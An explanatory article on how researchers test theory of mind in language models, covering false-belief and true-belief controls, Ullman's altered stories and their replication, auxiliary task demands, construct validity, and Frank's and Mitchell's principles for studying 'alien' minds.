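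More reasoning hardly changed o3-mini's average score, but it made the model much more likely to treat characters as mistaken, whether or not they were. A study using only false-belief questions would have reported a rise from 62.5% to 99.5% and missed the problem. By contrast, o1 improved on true-belief questions with more reasoning. Children who understand false beliefs also sometimes fail true-belief questions, but o3-mini's score of 28.5% is low enough to suggest that it was often following the usual false-belief story instead of working out what the character believed.

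De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) ran the closest recent repeat of Ullman's test in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. They wrote a new story for each of his alterations, in case newer models had learned from the published stories. They report results for seven of the eight alterations, leaving out the one with the question about the person who moved the object. Each story had two questions, and a model got full marks only if its reasoning was also correct.

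The 2023 failures had largely disappeared. Five of the alterations were a transparent box with a misleading label, a character who cannot read, a trusted friend, a label the character had written, and a phone call about the move. On the ten questions about these, Claude scored 10, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini each scored 9, and GPT-5 scored 8.5. With its reasoning switched off, Claude scored only 7, and it earned some of those points by correcting itself when asked to explain its answer. De Haan and colleagues think that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding solutions they were already capable of finding.

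The other two alterations still caused failures. When someone moved a flower between transparent containers, or from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase, every model scored zero except GPT-5, which got half marks on the transparent version. In its reasoning about the chest version, Claude called the story "a classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu, who had left the room, would look where he had put the flower. De Haan and colleagues suspect that the models fail because the solution requires picturing the scene.

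The wording may partly explain the failures. In Ullman's version of the "on" story, John looks around the room when he returns. The new version says only that Adu enters and doesn't know what happened, so a reader could reasonably answer that Adu would first go to the chest. De Haan and colleagues did not test people on these stories, and they used only one story per alteration, far fewer than the dozens of items Frank asked for. Their results are better evidence that newer models can handle most of Ullman's alterations than that they cannot handle the remaining two.

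Even the passes are somewhat doubtful, because the alterations are now well known. Ullman had declined to publish a systematic set because he feared that developers would train models on it without anyone learning what the models had understood. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Felix Sosa and Ullman use the term "training away" for what happens when developers of closed models keep updating them on new test items, so that scores rise while the underlying computation stays the same. De Haan and colleagues' stories were new, but Ullman's method for creating them had been public for almost three years. Training on his examples is unlikely to be the whole explanation, however, since the transparent containers and the "on" story had been public for just as long.

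## What does a pass or a failure show about understanding?

When GPT-5 answers most of Ullman's altered stories correctly, a researcher still needs an argument to conclude that it has theory of mind, which is a much broader ability. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a task measures what it is meant to measure. Frank was asking researchers to argue for their task's construct validity when he wanted them to explain why it was a good choice.

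A task can have good construct validity for children but poor validity for language models. A four-year-old who passes the Sally-Anne task has probably heard few stories like it, so memory is an unlikely explanation. Memory is a serious possibility when a model that passes was trained on a large part of the internet.

### Children as "alien" minds

In *Baby steps*, Frank asks readers to imagine first contact with an alien intelligence. A scientist might want to know whether the aliens understand other minds or can reason about cause and effect. Developmental psychologists, he writes, have been asking such questions for years about "another kind of alien intelligence: human children". Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, quotes the passage in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, which is based on her 2025 keynote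 at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

Children are a useful comparison because they often give right answers without understanding them. Mitchell points out that many learn to count before they know what the numbers mean. A child may recite the numbers up to ten but hand over a random pile when asked for four blocks. *Baby steps* cites a 2012 study of what children learn when they learn to count. Developmental psychologists use new materials to rule out past experience as an explanation, and control conditions to check whether a simple association would produce the same answer.

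Frank hoped that such methods would help researchers understand a model's representations, the ways it encodes information internally. He presented them as a complement to computational methods, and his references include one example, Atticus Geiger and colleagues' work on "causal abstractions". Researchers using this method change part of a network's internal activity and check whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. In the story about Maya's scarf, a researcher would look for activity that encodes where Maya thinks the scarf is, change it from "drawer" to "cupboard", and see whether the model's answer changes to match.

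In a thread on 10 April 2023, Frank wrote that there were already "some ground rules" for deciding what it means to "have" an ability. In March, he had raised a problem with comparing models and children at all. He remarked that people expected ChatGPT to reason with all the internet's knowledge, while a five-year-old only had to understand a single new theory-of-mind or causal reasoning task.

Frank (2023) returned to this problem in an article about why language models need so much more data than children. He argued that part of the apparent difference between models and children might come from the tests, because models often get complex reasoning tasks while children get simple ones with a lot of support. He wanted researchers to test both in the same way, and to have unambiguous evidence that the models were passing the tests without having memorized them.

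Kosinski's study is partly an exception, because he gave the models short stories much like the ones children hear. But he too thought the comparison put the models at a disadvantage.

### How a test can hide an ability

An auxiliary task demand is a difficulty in a test that is separate from the ability being measured. A child may understand that Maya is mistaken but fail to follow the question, forget part of the story, or blurt out where the scarf really is. Hu and Frank asked whether these demands also affect language models, and whether they affect weaker models more.

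They distinguish an easier test from a purer one, which relies less on skills other than the one being tested. In an arithmetic test, larger numbers make the arithmetic harder, while word problems add a reading task even if the arithmetic stays the same.

In early 2024, Hu and Frank tested 13 openly available models from five families, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They measured four abilities, none of which was theory of mind, each in a more demanding and a less demanding way.

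| Ability | Less demanding test | More demanding test | Did the gap shrink reliably with size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning: completing a pattern of digits | Compare the probabilities the model gives to set answers | Have the model write the answer | Yes, p = 0.009 |
| Reflective reasoning: resisting a tempting wrong answer | Compare the probabilities of the right and the tempting answer | Have the model write the answer | No |
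| Predicting the last word of a passage | Read off the word's probability after the passage | Ask which word comes next, then read off its probability | Yes, p = 0.005 |
| Judging grammar | Compare the probabilities of two sentences | Ask which sentence is more grammatical | Yes, p = 0.046 |

The p-value is the probability of finding a pattern at least this strong if model size made no difference to the gap. In one reflective item, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3.

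The more demanding tests generally produced lower scores. Hu and Frank call the difference the "demand gap", and it was usually larger for smaller models. For the three abilities scored as right or wrong, they measured the gap as the log odds of a correct answer on the less demanding test minus the log odds on the more demanding one. If a model answers a share *p* of the questions correctly, its log odds are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). For example, if a small model scores 80% on the less demanding test and 50% on the more demanding one, its gap is about 1.39. If a large model scores 95% and 90%, its gap is about 0.75.

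Hu and Frank found a similar effect when they tested ten versions of one model, OLMo 7B, saved at different points in its training. On both analogies and word prediction, the less demanding test revealed the ability earlier. A researcher who used only the more demanding test would have concluded that the ability appeared later than it did.

The evidence is weaker for some models and abilities than for others. In the Pythia models, the gap changed little with model size on three of the four abilities, and the result for grammar only just met the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Hu and Frank also used only one prompt per task to ask the models questions about language, although Frank had complained in 2023 about conclusions drawn from a single prompt. They point to an earlier study by Hu and Roger Levy that found similar results with three prompts, in English and Chinese.

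The models were also quite different from those in the theory-of-mind debate. All 13 were base models, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. A chat model should have less trouble with a direct question, so the gaps might be smaller for GPT-4 or its successors. Hu and Frank could not check this with closed models because they needed the probabilities of individual words.

### What this means for false-belief tests

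If the same pattern holds for theory of mind, some early models may have failed false-belief stories despite having more of the ability than their scores showed. The pattern would also weaken Kosinski's argument from the rise in scores. Hu and Frank point out that the model size at which an ability seems to appear depends partly on the test. The newer models may therefore have scored higher partly or entirely because they got better at handling the task, rather than at reasoning about beliefs.

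The answer format does little to explain GPT-3.5's failures on Ullman's stories, though. Ullman used the less demanding kind of test, which reads off the probabilities of the possible next words, and GPT-3.5 still assigned a probability close to 1 to Mark thinking the cat was in the basket.

A difficulty in the story is a more plausible excuse for a failure. To answer the question about the transparent bag, a reader has to know what transparent plastic is like, infer that Sam can see the popcorn, and decide that what she sees matters more than the label. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman cite Hu and Frank on this point and warn that stories designed to trip models up may shift the test from "pure" theory of mind towards general reasoning.

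This qualification is notable because Ullman, in 2023, gave such failures more weight than a high average score. It matters much more for the stories with transparent containers than for the story about Mark, who moved the cat himself.

Reducing a test's demands does not always make it a better measure of understanding. Fixed answer options can contain clues. Hu and Frank also mention a study by West and colleagues in which models did better at writing answers than at choosing between them. Hu and Frank suggest that the wrong options in that study may have been deliberately tricky. A researcher therefore has to say which demands a test adds and check them separately, for instance by asking the model whether Sam can see into the bag.

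### The same answers or the same process?

Even with a perfectly pure test, researchers would still disagree about what the score means. Hu, Sosa and Ullman think that researchers who disagree about theory of mind in models are often answering different questions. Some ask whether a model gives the same answers as people, while others ask whether it reaches them in the same way.

They describe the difference with a function, *f*(*A*) = *M*. *A* is an action that someone observes, such as Maya walking to the drawer, *M* is the mental state the observer infers, and *f* is the computation that leads from *A* to *M*. A person and a model may infer the same *M* in every story a researcher tries, but use different versions of *f*. In that case, the person and the model will probably give different answers to some other story.

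If Ullman's multiplying machine looked up the answers in a stored table, it would match people's behaviour on easy questions without using their method.

Someone who says that a model "has" theory of mind could therefore mean any of three things. The weakest claim is that the model's answers match people's. A stronger claim is that it also uses the same computation as people. The strongest adds that this computation works like a theory, meaning that the model has a general picture of how beliefs and desires cause actions and uses it to infer the beliefs behind an action.

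The strongest claim is controversial even when applied to people. Some psychologists think people understand others by simulating what they would do themselves, while others think people perceive some mental states fairly directly. People may also sometimes use something like a lookup table, as they do when they recall memorised multiplication tables. A sceptic who requires a model to use the same computation as people therefore needs to specify which computation that is.

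Whether a model meets the standard of matching human behaviour also depends on which behaviour a researcher tests. Hu and her colleagues cite a 2023 study by Zhou and colleagues in which GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 could track what characters believed but had trouble using this to decide what to do. Theory of mind includes using beliefs to predict behaviour, so a model can match people on one part of the ability and not on another.

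Looking inside the models may help answer the question about computation. In another 2023 study the review cites, Jamali and colleagues found that the models' internal activity carried information about whether a belief was true or false. This is suggestive, but a model can carry information it never uses, so a method like Geiger's, which changes the activity and checks whether the answer changes, would provide stronger evidence.

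### Where Frank stands between Kosinski and the sceptics

Kosinski's argument for crediting the models with theory of mind is largely about consistency. If their answers do not show it, he argued, children's answers to the same kind of story may not show it either. Anyone who accepts the children's answers but rejects the models' should be able to explain the difference.

Hu and her colleagues reply with the mirror test, in which an animal or a child with a red dot on its forehead looks in a mirror. Touching its own forehead counts as evidence that it recognises itself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but its success would not show that the test is useless for children.

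This is a good answer to Kosinski because it shows that a test can be valid for one kind of subject and not for another. The analogy is limited, however, because the engineer built the robot to pass, whereas nobody appears to have built GPT-3.5 to pass false-belief tasks. To show that a model is like the robot, a sceptic has to find its shortcut. A red dot on the wall would be enough to expose the robot's shortcut, and a true-belief control can expose a language model's.

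Some sceptics, such as Sap, would not accept even a near-perfect score. They are right that an average can hide a systematic failure. But if no test score could count in a model's favour, the claim that it lacks theory of mind would be untestable, so sceptics should say what other evidence would be enough.

Frank agrees with the sceptics that a right answer is not enough to show understanding, and he wants to know what abstractions produced it. Unlike them, he treats failures with similar suspicion. Hu and Frank warn against both overclaiming and underclaiming what models can do. They conclude that performance reflects a model's underlying capacities "seen through the lens of researchers' design choices", so neither a pass nor a failure measures an ability directly.

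That position also differs from Ullman's starting assumption that a model lacks theory of mind, because Frank's rules put the burden of proof on both sides. But his approach may leave the question open for a long time, because it sets no score at which a researcher should decide.

### From testing models to learning from them

Frank's later work is more about what models can teach psychologists than about whether models have a particular ability. Open access to models links this to his earlier work. He had called for such access in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023, and his experiments with Hu depended on it.

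Frank and Noah Goodman, also at Stanford, developed the idea in *Cognitive modeling using artificial intelligence* (2025). Scientists have long used AI models as theories of the mind, but current models can work with much the same words and images that people encounter. Frank and Goodman think the most exciting way to use this ability is to train models on about as much data as a person gets, then test them with careful experiments. Such models could help explain and predict human behaviour.

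Commercial chatbots learn from far more language than children do. In Stanford Engineering's *The future of language learning*, a podcast interview, Frank estimated that GPT-3 had been exposed to 500 billion words, while a 16-month-old has heard perhaps 15 million. That is more than 30,000 times as many. The child also sees and touches things, and learns from people who respond to her. Frank's BabyView study puts small cameras on children's heads to record some of that experience, partly so that researchers can train more childlike models on it.

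If GPT-4 passes a false-belief test, psychologists learn little about how a four-year-old does it, because GPT-4 was trained on far more text than any four-year-old has read. If a model trained on a few years of a child's experience passed a well-controlled test, that would show that such experience can be enough for that kind of learner to pass, but it would not prove that children learn in the same way.

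Frank discussed these ideas again in March 2026 with Gary Lupyan, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, on the podcast Many Minds. The host, Kensy Cooperrider, writes in the episode notes that as language models master language they also master other abilities, including "possibly theory of mind." The phrase comes from Cooperrider's summary of the conversation, so it can't be taken as Frank's verdict.

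### Mitchell's six principles

Mitchell has done the most to bring Frank's proposal to AI researchers. At NeurIPS in 2025, she told a large audience to study AI with methods developed for babies and animals, and she credited Frank's article for the framing. She did so again in a 2026 Quanta Magazine podcast, *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, where she also said that, as a computer scientist, she had never had to take a course in experimental methods.

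Her six principles overlap with Frank's rules but go beyond them. She asks researchers to be aware of their tendency to see human qualities in machines, to test other explanations with control experiments, and to vary the test items. They should also investigate the mechanism behind a score, distinguish what a system does from what it can do (the problem Hu and Frank examined), and study the system's failures.

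Mitchell illustrates good controls with the case of Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s who answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. Many scientists believed he could do arithmetic, but the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when he could not see the questioner's face or when the questioner did not know the answer. His right answers came from an ability to read people's expressions, which showed him when to stop tapping, rather than from arithmetic.

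Another example shows how long it can take to settle what a test measures. In 2007 J. K. Hamlin and colleagues reported that infants prefer a puppet that helps another up a hill to one that pushes it down. In 2012 a second group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top only when it had been helped, and found that infants preferred whichever puppet was paired with the bouncing. Hamlin challenged those results in 2015. In 2024 a much larger study in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. By then Hamlin and Frank had written a paper together on simplicity and validity in infant research, which *Baby steps* cites.

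Mitchell's own research shows why correct answers from newer models can be misleading. Her group gave OpenAI's o3 and two other reasoning models visual puzzles in text form and asked for both the answer and the rule behind it. When the models answered correctly, about 70% of their stated rules matched what the puzzle's designer intended, compared with about 90% for people. A model may not have used the rule it stated, so the 70% is only a rough guide to its reasoning. Researchers could adapt this method to false-belief stories by asking models why Maya will look in the drawer, then changing the story to see whether the stated reason predicts the next answer.
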